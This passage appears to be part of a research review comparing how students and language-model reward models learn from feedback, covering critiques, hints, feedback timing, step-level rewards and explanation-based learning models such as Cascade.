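After ten rounds, the comments still raised the accuracy of three Llama models on AIME by 27 to 33 percentage points more than a bare "The answer is wrong!" did. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the difference was 7 to 13 points. The newer Llama models gained at least as much as the older one on both tests, which somewhat supports the idea that more capable models use comments better.

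Two multiplication tasks show more directly how unfamiliar material limits the use of feedback. The Claude models reached near-perfect accuracy with ordinary five-digit numbers. When the task used the rules of base-16 arithmetic, no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. The feedback on the second task was also worse, but the models fell short even of a target adjusted for that. However, Jiang and colleagues found that the frequency of a question's subject in training data did not explain resistance to feedback. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may use feedback better.

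### The same kinds of comments for a small and a large model

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models of different ability, the small Qwen3-8B and the larger Gemini 3 Flash, revise the same flawed answers with and without feedback. A language model had planted four types of error, one at a time, in answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive users became a command that deletes all users. The researchers repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

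| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Gain in points | Gain as a share of what was left to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 | 61% |
| Planted, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |

Both predictions hold here. The large model gained fewer points because it had fewer errors left to fix, but feedback helped it with a larger share of them. Both models did better with feedback, so there is no reversal. The automated check of whether a revision fixed the problem agreed well with human judgments on planted errors but poorly on real complaints, so the figures for planted errors are more reliable.

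In the same experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions of each answer without seeing the feedback. For the small model, it preferred the revision made with feedback, by 51% to 34%. For the large model, it preferred the one made without feedback, by 38% to 27%, and called the rest ties. A reader relying on these verdicts would wrongly conclude that the effect of feedback reverses, helping weak models and harming strong ones.

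The judge often chose the wrong revision. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, the judge chose it 81% of the time for the small model but only 55% of the time for the large one. Errors that a capable model can't find unaided are apparently hard for a capable judge to notice too. Studies that use AI judges could therefore underestimate the value of feedback, especially for the most capable learners.

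### Reward models that had already learned preferences

Ye and colleagues' results look more like a true reversal, and they don't depend on an AI judge. Critiques generally helped their two base models but not Command R, which had already learned from preference data. The effect also varied by test. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. PandaLM is another test, with 762 pairs, each labelled by three people.

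| Test | Llama 2 7B | Command base | Command R | Command R's accuracy without critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +4 | +13 | −1 | 39% |
| Trick questions | +6 | +10 | +9 | 74% |
| Safety | +3 | +9 | −1 | 75% |
| Reasoning | +20 | +13 | −3 | 90% |
| PandaLM | +17 | +14 | −12 | 63% |

Command R had plenty of room to improve on chat and PandaLM, but critiques didn't help there, so a ceiling effect can't fully explain its results. On trick questions, it gained almost as much from critiques as its base model did, so its earlier training hadn't made critiques useless in general.

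Critiques from all six critics lowered Command R's accuracy on PandaLM by 9 to 12 points, and GPT-4 Turbo's lowered it the most. A weak critic can't easily explain this drop. The same GPT-4 Turbo critiques greatly improved both base models on that test, so they must have contained useful information.

Without critiques, Command R was 27 points ahead of its base model on PandaLM. With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, both scored about 51%. Similarly, the taught and untaught children in the 2015 experiment did not differ significantly when they received feedback. Command R may have come to rely on the critiques and made less use of what it had already learned. The change in format may also have hurt it. If its earlier preference data had no critiques attached, adding them would have changed the kind of text it had to score, and it had only 155 training steps to adjust.

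### Guidance in the prompt and changes to the parameters

Whether feedback can add to what a model already knows also depends on how the model receives it. In Ye and Benton's experiments, guidance in the prompt didn't help the more capable reward model, Claude Haiku 4.5, even when each task had its own guidance. Qwen3-8B, however, recovered around 35% of the performance gap when its prompt included a few of the expert's graded answers to the same task.

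Fine-tuning Haiku on the expert's feedback still recovered the whole gap, so Haiku had not reached a ceiling. The feedback evidently contained something that Haiku lacked but didn't pick up from a prompt. Testing only prompts would have wrongly suggested that the more capable model had nothing left to learn from the expert.

In another comparison, the more capable model gained more. Ye and Benton used the expert's comments to rewrite the policy's instructions instead of the reward model's. Haiku recovered 25% of the gap and Qwen3-8B recovered none. The two models worked on different tasks, research plans and stories, so the difference in gains may not be due to ability.

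### Worked examples that lower a model's score

Worked examples in a prompt seem to help stronger models less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with and without step-by-step examples on mathematics problems. The examples didn't improve the reasoning of recent strong models, which tended not to use them, though they may still help weaker models. Their main effect was to show the model how to format its answer. As models get stronger, the examples seem to stop helping rather than start doing harm.

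Models trained to write long reasoning before they answer can do worse when given examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested several such models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, using examples that were relevant to each problem and included full reasoning. Every model was less accurate with examples than without them on both tests, and accuracy fell further as the number of examples grew.

The style of the examples probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell for some models that had been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that wrote the examples. The format may still have been unfamiliar, though, since a model trained on one question at a time may have seen few prompts full of other solutions.

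Other evidence suggests that examples can hurt because they don't match the question, rather than because the learner already knows too much. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gave models correctly answered examples whose inputs differed in kind from the question. Accuracy fell, particularly for smaller models and harder tasks. On a sentiment-classification test, it was sometimes lower than with no examples at all. If too much knowledge were the cause, accuracy should have fallen less for smaller models.

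### Hints that adapt to the model

Some developers adjust the amount of help to what a model can already do. The reason lies in how GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, learns from a group of attempts. If a share p of the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 − p and each failure −p. The average squared advantage is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance of a pass/fail outcome is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed, and highest when half succeed. It is 0.11 when one attempt in eight succeeds, compared with 0.25 when half do.

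*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) introduces SEELE, a method that gives a model the beginning of a correct solution as a hint and adjusts the hint's length to keep the model's success rate around 50%. For each problem, it tries hints over several rounds and uses the success rate with each to predict the right length. A weak model gets more of the solution, and the hints shrink as it improves. Salden, Aleven and colleagues similarly faded worked examples according to each student's understanding.

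*ADHint* (2025) found that performance was best with a hint ratio of 20% and fell when hints were longer or shorter. At that ratio, the average reward stayed between 0.5 and 0.7. Longer hints made success too easy and biased the updates.

These results peak at a middling rate of success with the hint, not at a middling level of prior knowledge. A model that already succeeds in half of its attempts needs no hint to reach the peak. A model that always fails has the most to gain, provided the hint is long enough for it to use.

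The learner must also be able to succeed later without the hint. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes hints after reading the question, one of the learner's failed attempts and a reference solution. Training rewards this model more for hints that produce a mix of successes and failures without the learner relying on them too heavily. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the less a success depends on the hint, the more it carries over to attempts without one. A comment can therefore suit a learner's level and still teach little if the learner relies on it too heavily to succeed.

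### An experiment to separate the explanations

The model results don't yet establish a true expertise reversal. The shrinking gain in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues is mostly a ceiling effect, and Haiku's result reflects trouble learning from prompts. Command R and the reasoning models did lose accuracy, but a format mismatch is at least as plausible a cause as prior knowledge. Weak critics probably added to Command R's loss on some tests, since GPT-4 Turbo's critiques barely changed its RewardBench average, while critiques from the other five critics lowered it by several points.

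Comparing Command R with its base model also has a basic weakness. Cohere's further training changed more than the model's knowledge of preferences. A better experiment would follow the example of Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson and control the knowledge directly. Researchers could take one base model, train copies of it on 0, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 preference pairs, and then train each copy on the same new pairs under four conditions:

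1. no critiques
2. critiques from a strong critic
3. the same critiques, reworded in a style familiar to the model
4. neutral text of the same length, such as a description of the answer's topic

For the third condition, they could adapt a prompt from *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026). The prompt instructs a language model to rewrite a hint in the style of another model's reasoning. The rewriter can rephrase, reorder and split the hint but can't add mathematical content. Some copies should also be trained with critiques for much longer, so that they have time to adapt to the new format.

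The researchers would then sort the test pairs by whether the critiques favoured the answer that people preferred. This would separate harm done by misleading critiques from harm done by critiques in general.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | The gain shrinks towards zero as earlier training increases, but doesn't become a loss |
| Format mismatch | Neutral text also does harm, and rewording or longer training removes most of the loss |
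| Weak critic | The loss occurs only on pairs where the critiques favour the wrong answer |
| True reversal | The loss grows with earlier training, even when the critiques are right and the format is familiar |

Testing four levels of earlier training would also show whether critiques help most at a middle level, which comparing two models can't. If they helped most after 5,000 or 50,000 pairs, the reward model would have needed some knowledge of preferences to make full use of the critiques.

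## Whether the timing of feedback matters

"Timing" can refer to how soon feedback follows an attempt, whether it comes at each step or only at the end, or at what stage of learning it comes. *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning* (Li, Ou and Lee, 2025) shows that researchers define immediate feedback differently. Some use the term for feedback during a task, some for feedback right after an error, and some for feedback right after the lesson. A student who practises a grammar rule for a month and then hears a correction in mid-sentence gets feedback soon after the error but long after the lesson.

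### Immediate and delayed feedback for students

*Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning* (Kulik and Kulik, 1988) combined 53 studies and found that the better timing depended on the type of study. Immediate feedback usually worked better in studies that used actual classroom quizzes and course material, while delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments on how well people learn the content of a test. Laboratory studies of list learning had mixed results.

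Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, add that delayed feedback worked better in seven of the eight studies in that meta-analysis that gave a multiple-choice test five to seven days later. The results were less clear in Smith's own count of 39 studies of long-term memory, where delayed feedback was significantly better in 16, immediate feedback in 12, and 11 found no significant difference.

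Students in a busy course may ignore late feedback because they have moved on to other work. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* gives this as a possible reason why classroom and laboratory results differ.

The largest classroom test is *ManyClasses 1*, organised by Motz and Emily Fyfe. According to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021), it collected data on more than 2,000 students in 38 courses across 17 disciplines at five American universities. Within each class, the researchers randomised whether feedback on assignments came immediately or after a few days, then compared results on later class assessments.

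The estimated effect of timing was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so neither schedule had a general advantage. None of the 40 class and student characteristics that the researchers chose in advance credibly changed the effect. The researchers found hints that delay helps modestly in some kinds of class, but the trial included few of these.

In an experiment in a single course, described in Learning and the Brain's *Sooner or Later*, Hillary Mullet's team gave college students the same feedback on mathematics problems either at submission or a week later. The students who waited scored about 8% higher on exam questions that applied the material to new problems, according to The Learning Scientists. They disliked the delay, and some thought it had hurt their learning, so students' preferences may be a poor guide to timing.

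### Why a delay could help a student

Psychologists have proposed several ways that delaying feedback could help, one of which is spacing. People remember material better when they study it on separate occasions than when they study it twice in a row. A student who answers correctly and sees the correct answer at once gets two encounters in a row, while delayed feedback spreads them out. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (2006), a meta-analysis of 317 experiments, found that the best gap between study sessions grows with the time until the final test. Smith and Kimball cite estimates that, for long intervals, the best gap is 5% to 20% of that time, or a day and a half to six days for a test in 30 days.

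Delayed feedback may also help by giving the student time to forget the wrong answer. Someone who guesses that the first American zoo opened in New York, and immediately learns that it was Philadelphia, still has New York in mind. If the correction comes a few days later, the wrong answer may have faded and may interfere less with the right one.

Delayed feedback may also help because the student may have to recall the question and their answer again, and recalling something correctly strengthens the memory of it. This helps only if the student makes the effort to recall them.

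Smith and Kimball tested the spacing and forgetting accounts with 103 undergraduates, who studied trivia facts and tried to recall each one about eight to ten minutes later. The students saw the correct answer either immediately after that attempt or about eight minutes later, and took a final test after a week. Delaying the answer should help students keep answers they got right the first time if spacing explains the benefit of delay, or correct answers they got wrong if forgetting explains it.

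Delaying feedback made students 15 percentage points more likely to repeat a correct answer but had no systematic effect on whether they corrected wrong ones, which favours the explanation that delay helps by spacing out practice. Delayed feedback also lost its advantage in final scores when students studied the fact again, or took another test on it, about eight minutes after the feedback, because students with immediate feedback then had spaced practice too. The extra test raised final scores somewhat more than the extra study did, as expected if retrieval also helps.

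This may be one reason *ManyClasses 1* found no difference, since students who revise for an exam get spaced practice regardless of when their feedback arrives. The trivia experiment has limited bearing on comments that include explanations, because its feedback consisted only of correct answers and its final test measured memory of facts.

### What a delay means for a model

If a model's parameters don't change between an attempt and the feedback on it, the length of the delay makes no difference, because the model hasn't forgotten its wrong answer or consolidated its right one.

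For a reward model, the nearest counterpart to a student's delay is the number of training updates between two encounters with the same material. A developer could show the model the same preference pair and critique twice in a row, or show it 1,000 other pairs in between. Those other pairs might partly overwrite what the model had learned, which would make a spacing effect possible. Making a generative reward model judge the pair again before it sees the critique could also be a counterpart to a student's renewed retrieval. Neither idea seems to have been tested directly in reward models.

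In *Applying a connectionist description of feedback timing*, Clariana, Wagner and Roher Murphy used a connectionist model, a type of neural network, to predict that students would remember their first answers better after delayed feedback. The forgetting account predicts that students would remember wrong first answers less well after a delay. The researchers tested their prediction on 52 high-school students but did not test it on a network that learns from comments.

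### Feedback that goes stale

Delay affects a model mainly because its feedback can go out of date. A reward model learns from answers that the policy or another model wrote earlier. As training changes the policy, its new answers may differ from those the reward model learned to judge.

Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the policy starts out writing answers of 100 to 200 words. A reward model that can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better" will learn "longer is better", which is correct for every answer in its training data. Once the policy writes 500-word answers, that rule is wrong, and more labels on the old answers wouldn't correct it, no matter how many were added.

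*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this argument more generally. The reward model parameters that best fit the first policy's answers are usually not the best ones for a later policy. Training may therefore fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels on the old answers and unlimited reinforcement learning. This applies when the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, as in the example.

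Written comments can become outdated too. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, argue that a policy makes coarse mistakes early in training and subtle ones later. A critic that learned from the early mistakes may keep giving advice the policy already follows. They report that a frozen critic's comments became less useful as the policy improved.

The ECHO method trains the critic and the policy together. The critic writes several comments on one attempt, the policy tries again with each, and the critic gets a higher reward for comments that lead to better attempts. On four tests of tasks such as web shopping and household planning, Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with ordinary GRPO. But ordinary GRPO had no critic, so the difference reflects both the effect of having comments and the effect of keeping them suited to the policy as it changes.

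Wang and colleagues better isolated the effect of using new critiques with MetaRM, their model for predicting a critique's reward. They trained MetaRM on critiques written before reinforcement learning began, then froze one version and kept updating another on new critiques. Reward models that started from a Qwen model averaged 55.5% when trained with the updated version and 54.9% with the frozen one. Those that started from a Llama model averaged 63.6% with the updated version and 62.7% with the frozen one.

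The benefit was less than one percentage point, and it may not have come entirely from freshness, because the updated version also learned from more critiques. Updating too aggressively lowered the Qwen average to 54.1%.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) presents DIAL, a method that adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers without collecting new preferences on them. Policies trained this way learned faster and scored higher on the true reward than policies trained with a fixed reward model. Ye and Benton, by contrast, collected fresh expert judgments in every round.

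However, a model's most recent answers aren't always its best training data. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a base model learned more from preference pairs written by a much stronger model than from its own, probably because the stronger model's answers were better. Two instruction-tuned models did better with their own pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise concludes that a mismatch with the current policy isn't the only factor in how well preference data works, and perhaps not the main one. These experiments trained policies directly on preferences, so they don't show how recent a reward model's data should be.

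Feedback can become outdated for students too if it describes an essay they would no longer write. In one study that Li, Ou and Lee review, graduate students got comments on their writing either every two weeks during a 12-week course or only in the last two weeks. The regular comments led to more fluent writing and more complex sentences but didn't significantly improve grammatical accuracy.

### Feedback at each step or only at the end

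*Supporting Learning From Text* (Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 104 comparisons with 6,124 readers, from primary school to university. It compares feedback that interrupted reading with feedback that came after the student had finished the text. In every case, students answered questions or filled in blanks and received feedback immediately or soon after.

Feedback after reading had an average effect of g = 0.46, compared with 0.23 during reading. The type of feedback mattered only after reading.

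| Feedback | After reading (g) | During reading (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Correct answer | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Elaborated, such as an explanation | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The 0.92 comes from only six comparisons and doesn't differ significantly from the 0.61 for correct answers, though both are significantly higher than the 0.14 for right-or-wrong feedback. Swart and colleagues think that interruptions make readers divide their working memory between the text and the feedback, and that longer comments take up more of it. If so, an explanation given during reading can teach no more than a shorter comment, even though it contains more information.

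Differences between students may partly explain this result. Feedback helped university students much more than secondary-school students (effect sizes of 0.50 and 0.09), and studies of secondary-school students more often gave it during reading. The coders also agreed less about timing than about any other feature. In the only experiment that compared the two schedules directly, feedback during reading worked better on one test and equally well on another, but each group had only ten students.

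Language learning often shows the opposite pattern. Li, Ou and Lee conclude that corrections during a conversation task generally work better than corrections afterwards, although three studies found no advantage. Two studies of writing also favoured comments during the task. A student corrected during a conversation can use the correction in the next sentence, whereas a reader has to go back to following the text.

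For models, "step-level" usually describes which part of an answer the feedback covers, not when it arrives. The policy typically writes the whole solution before a reward model scores each step, so the feedback doesn't interrupt it. The closest classroom equivalent is homework that a teacher marks line by line after the student hands it in. Results on interrupted reading therefore don't predict whether step-level rewards will help a model.

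*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as the sum of the scores for each step. If each correct step in the algebra solution earns 1 point, the faulty solution gets 4 points for its four correct steps, even though its final answer is wrong. If the policy added ten true but pointless lines, it would earn 14 points, while a correct five-line solution would earn 5.

Step scores also usually come from another model, which can be biased (*VeriGate*, 2026). A reliable check of the final answer is harder to exploit but doesn't locate the mistake. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) therefore tests mixtures of the two on small language models, with step scores making up 90%, 50% or 10% of the total reward. The aim is to keep the reasoning coherent without making the final answers less accurate.

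Developers can also turn final-answer labels into step labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If seven of eight continuations from step two reach the correct answer, x = 8, but only one of eight from step three does, the score falls from 0.875 to 0.125, which shows that the mistake is in step three. PRIME, another method in the survey, derives step rewards from final labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new answers, which also helps keep the reward model from becoming outdated.

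A reward model may learn to judge steps without any step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a generative reward model called TIPS marks each step of a solution and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward only for that prediction. According to the paper, this reward favours careful checking of steps when the prediction depends on such checking.

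That condition doesn't always hold. A reward model can determine that x = −2 is wrong by substituting it into the original equation, without finding the faulty step. With human preferences, a right verdict is even weaker evidence of sound reasoning. The closest controlled test for preferences compares RM-NLHF with the verdict-only model. It examines feedback on a critique's main arguments, so the value of feedback on each step of a reward model's reasoning remains untested for preferences.

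### Comments early and late in learning

Teachers often reduce their help as students learn. With faded worked examples, a student might first study all five lines of a solved equation, then get a similar one with the last line missing, then one with the last two missing, until they solve a whole equation alone.

The best time to fade out worked examples seems to depend more on what a student knows than on how long they have been learning. Salden, Aleven and colleagues got better results when they faded examples according to each student's understanding than when they followed a fixed schedule. Worked examples also help both when students first learn a skill and when they practise it, so the stage of learning alone doesn't determine whether they work.

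Li, Ou and Lee describe one study that varied how soon students got corrections after a grammar lesson. Students who got them soon after the lesson learned more than those who got them in the final session. But the early group also had more practice afterwards in which to use the corrections. Their advantage could come from that extra practice rather than from getting corrections at a particular stage of learning.

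Hints for models can fade in a similar way. SEELE, described earlier, gives a policy less of the solution as the policy improves. *No More Stale Feedback* reviews StepHint, which splits a stronger model's solution into steps and gives the policy the first few. A developer can vary how many steps are left for the policy to find.

Comments on mistakes may have to become more specific as training goes on, even as the amount of help shrinks. A general hint can fix a coarse mistake, but a nearly correct solution needs a comment that finds the one remaining fault. ECHO encourages the critic to find such faults by giving it a reward of

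ln((1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)),

where s₀ and s₁ are the scores before and after the comment, with 1 as the maximum, and η is a small positive constant. With η close to zero, raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic about 0.69, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06.

A comment that is too hard for a learner to use at first may also become usable later. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* found that larger models followed the same critiques more closely than smaller ones and improved their answers more. The paper predicts that a single model will similarly get better at using critiques as it trains, and reports that updating the critic along with the policy worked better than keeping the critic fixed. This supports adapting comments to the learner, but it doesn't show whether the same comment helps more early or late in training.

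The evidence on when comments help in reward-model training is also mixed. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues found that critiques from Command R+ gave an early advantage that faded with more training pairs. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, training that also rewarded good critiques did not consistently outperform verdict-only training until about step 70 of 150. Neither study tested the same comments at different stages of training.

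Feedback can come early or late in learning for both students and reward models, but there seems to be no direct test of whether this matters for reward models. Step-level feedback is only partly comparable, because it can interrupt a student but usually reaches a model after the attempt. A delay in clock time has no equivalent for models, though both kinds of learner can get feedback that no longer fits their current work.

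Researchers could test whether the stage of learning matters by training three copies of one reward model on the same 20,000 preference pairs in the same order. Each copy would also learn to imitate critiques for 5,000 of those pairs. One would get critiques with the first 5,000 pairs, another with the last 5,000, and the third at regular intervals. All three would then train on 5,000 more pairs without critiques, and be tested without them too. If they skipped this extra training, the copy that got critiques last might do best only because it had the least time to forget them.

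## Whether students and reward models gain for the same reasons

Students and reward models could both learn faster from comments for different reasons. Suppose each needs half as many examples when given an explanation of the right answer. The explanation might help the student by sparing them a search that overloads working memory, and help the reward model by passing on the judgments of a stronger model.

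If feedback helps students and reward models through the same mechanism, they should have more in common than the size of their gains. A change that removes the gain for students should also remove it for reward models, and both should tend to fail on the same kinds of problem.

### The case for a shared mechanism

The elimination view is the best argument for a shared mechanism. Students and reward models both have to choose among many hypotheses that fit the examples they have seen, and an explanation rules some of them out.

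A result from learning theory, the Blumer bound, shows how much this could help. Suppose a learner picks any hypothesis that fits all its examples, from a finite set H that includes the true one. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of being wrong on no more than a share ε of new cases, it needs at most about

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

randomly drawn examples, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 169 examples. If an explanation rules out all but 1,000 of the hypotheses, it is 100.

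In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues apply the bound to people. They taught novices merge sort, a way of sorting a list by merging shorter sorted lists. Novices who learned to merge first understood the material better than those who learned to sort first. The researchers suggest that someone who knows how to merge has fewer hypotheses to consider about how to sort.

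The bound holds for any learner that picks a hypothesis this way, but it doesn't show that students or reward models do. Teachers choose their examples instead of drawing them at random, and a reward model adjusts billions of parameters instead of picking from a finite list. Computer models of learning by explanation allow a closer test, because researchers can compare the models' steps with those of students.

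### Explanation-based learning

Explanation-based learning, a machine-learning method from the 1980s, generalises from an example by explaining it. Suppose a program has the rules of algebra and is given the equation 3x − 10 = x + 6 with its solution, x = 8. It proves each step from its rules. Because the proof doesn't depend on the particular numbers, the program stores the general result that ax + b = cx + d has the solution x = (d − b)/(a − c), as long as a and c differ. It can then solve similar equations in one step.

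Everything an explanation-based learning program stores already followed from its rules, so it gains speed rather than new knowledge. *Explanation-based learning of correctness* (VanLehn, Ball and Kowalski, 1990) called the method only superficially plausible as a model of the self-explanation effect.

In *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect* (1992), VanLehn, Jones and Chi returned to the physics students whom Chi and colleagues had recorded in 1989. They listed 62 rules that the examples and problems required, and independent judges found only 29 of them in the part of the textbook before the examples. After reading that part, the students averaged 5.5 out of 12 on a test of Newton's laws. By the end, the better solvers averaged 8.5 and the weaker ones 5.75. The better solvers had apparently learned physics that the text hadn't given them.

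The method therefore leaves out how a learner acquires new knowledge. It may better represent a generative reward model that can already do algebra and only has to write out a check of the answer.

### Cascade and the physics students

VanLehn and colleagues built Cascade, a program that can also fill gaps in its knowledge. It goes through a printed solution and tries to derive each line from its rules. One line in a textbook example gives the horizontal component of a force as −F cos 30°. A student who knew how to calculate the size of that component still couldn't explain the minus sign.

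When Cascade gets stuck like this, it looks for another derivation. If it finds none, it tries a much looser rule, such as that related quantities often have the same sign. Here, the force points towards the negative half of the axis, which would explain the minus sign. Cascade then stores a narrower rule, that the horizontal part of a force takes the sign of the nearest half of the axis, but keeps it only if it can finish deriving the line. The student reached much the same conclusion.

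Cascade also stores its derivations. When several rules could apply to a new problem, it first tries the one that worked at the matching point in a similar example. VanLehn and colleagues gave the program three examples and 23 problems and switched off different parts of it to see what each ability contributes.

| What Cascade could do | Problems solved | Correct rules learned | Wrong rules learned |
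|---|---|---|---|
| Explain examples, reuse derivations and copy lines from examples | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Explain examples and copy lines | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Explain examples only | 19 | 14 | 4 |
| Copy lines without explaining them | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The last row represents a student who reads the examples without explaining them. This version also produced wrong rules, but the researchers deleted any that didn't lead to a solution.

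Explaining the examples led Cascade to learn 20 extra rules, only eight of them while studying the examples and the other 12 later, while solving problems. Nine of those 12 depended on reusing derivations, which steered the program away from dead ends where it would have invented wrong rules. Explaining an example therefore also shortens Cascade's later searches, so the search view and the self-explanation view can both be right.

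Cascade reproduces four differences between the better and weaker solvers. The better ones solved more problems, noticed more often that they hadn't understood something, looked back at the examples less often, and read fewer lines when they did. To match the last two, the researchers had to assume that students reopened the book 1.7% to 9.2% of the times Cascade consulted a derivation.

VanLehn and Jones (1992), in *Learning by explaining examples to oneself*, then simulated nine students individually. For each one, they made Cascade explain only the parts of the examples that the student had explained, and it predicted 60% to 90% of what the student did on the later problems. This is a much stricter test than matching group averages. But they chose each simulated student's starting knowledge after examining the whole transcript, so these weren't true forecasts.

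Cascade does not model reading or forgetting. The researchers translated the textbook's prose into rules, and the program stores every derivation. When it got stuck and no loose rule would help, they added one. The simulations therefore show that filling gaps could produce the students' gains, but not that students fill gaps in this way. Cascade learned a rule from a loose one at 19 points, and the students showed signs of being stuck at only nine of them.

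### Choosing among possible explanations

One worked step can have many explanations. If c² = 5² + 12² becomes c² = 25 + 144, the 25 could come from 5², 5 × 5 or (−5)². *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp, 2026) proposes that people choose an explanation by comparing the structure of the two expressions.

Their program turns each expression into a tree that shows which numbers belong to which operation, then matches the parts of the two trees. The 25 is in the same place as 5², so the program tries 5² first. If that fails, it tries numbers and operations further away in the tree, and finally ones that aren't in the expression.

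The researchers tested the program on 70 steps from algebra, geometry, calculus and vector mathematics, which contained 120 changed numbers. In 104 cases, the first calculation it found that gave the right number was also the intended one, compared with a median of 32 for a search in random order and 62 for a search that tried what was visible on the page first. The program tested 93.8% fewer calculations than the random search before reaching the intended ones.

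A second example helped rule out the remaining wrong explanations. In all 16 tests of this, the first procedure that fitted both examples also worked on a third, as the elimination view predicts.

Lee and colleagues predict that people will prefer explanations based on nearby, matching parts of an expression, but the model doesn't reproduce any student data. It also leaves out part of what a student has to learn, because the researchers give it the numbers to use in a new problem and don't require it to work out when a procedure applies.

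The program narrows the choice without any comment because it favors nearby parts from the start. A hint such as "square the 5" would save the random search a lot of work but this program almost none. So even if students and reward models use comments in the same way, they may gain different amounts because they start with different preferences.

### Neural networks that learn by explaining

Reward models are neural networks, which makes Learning by Self-Explaining a closer comparison than the programs above. Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, developed this method mainly for classifying images. It has four steps:

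1. A model called the learner trains on the task in the usual way.
2. The learner explains some of its predictions.
3. A second model, the critic, assesses how useful the explanations are for doing the same task.
4. The learner trains again, on both the task and the critic's feedback.

In one version, the explanation is a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction, and the critic has to classify the image from that map alone. In another, it is a logical statement, for instance that a bird is a bluebird because it is small and has blue wings. A third version answers questions about images and explains its answers in sentences. When the feedback enters through the loss, the learner minimises

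L = L_task + λL_expl,

where L_task measures errors on the task, L_expl measures how far the explanations fall short of what the critic found useful, and λ sets how much the explanations count.

Stammer and colleagues report that the method can improve accuracy on new images, reduce reliance on misleading features, and produce explanations that better reflect how the learner reached its predictions. After training, the learner works without the critic. The version that writes sentences also answers before it explains, so the explanation can't help with that answer. Any improvement in its answers must come from training, as students' gains on a test come from having explained worked examples beforehand.

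The work was inspired by research on students but reproduces none of their data. It also leaves out the gap-filling that Cascade simulates. A student discovers a gap by failing to explain a line, while this learner relies on another model to assess its explanations. In the version that uses sentences, the critic is a language model with its own knowledge, so part of any gain could come from a better-informed teacher and extra training, consistent with the sceptical view.

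### Lombrozo's comparison of people and AI

Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) compares how people and AI systems learn without new information from outside. Such learning is puzzling because the learner seems to gain knowledge it didn't have. She argues that thinking puts existing knowledge into a more usable form. For example, an even number is easier to recognize as even in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

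She argues that both kinds of learner have to work out some conclusions on demand, because they have too little time and computing to work out every consequence of every fact and can't know in advance which ones they will need. Her comparison is about this shared problem, and she expects the underlying mechanisms to differ.

In one study she reviews, AI agents learned by trial and error. Some had to predict a written explanation along with the solution to a task, some received the explanation as input, and some had no explanation. On tasks about relations and causes, the agents that predicted explanations did better than the other two groups. They also relied less on easy but misleading features.

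This resembles the finding that students learn more from producing an explanation than from reading a teacher's, but the causes could easily differ. A student who explains has to make inferences, whereas the agents learned to predict explanations that the researchers had supplied, which is closer to imitation. Prediction may also have helped the agents because they can ignore an explanation in their input but have to represent at least some of its content to predict it.

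Lombrozo predicts that people and AI will differ more as AI systems overcome human limits on resources, or when these systems work in narrow areas where their needs are predictable. For example, a reward model that marks only algebra might learn a few reliable checks in training and gain little from reasoning afresh about each answer.

No published experiment seems to have given people and models the same materials both with and without explanations. Ai and colleagues came close. Some of their participants studied explanations from a program that had learned the sorting task, and those participants found better strategies, but the researchers tested only people. An experiment that tests both people and models should also compare their errors on each problem, as VanLehn and Jones did with Cascade, because two learners can improve by the same amount for different reasons.

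### Where the two learners differ

A reward model has no close counterpart to a student's limited working memory, because everything in its prompt stays available while it writes. This weakens the search view for reward models, since only the problem of attempts that all fail still applies to them.

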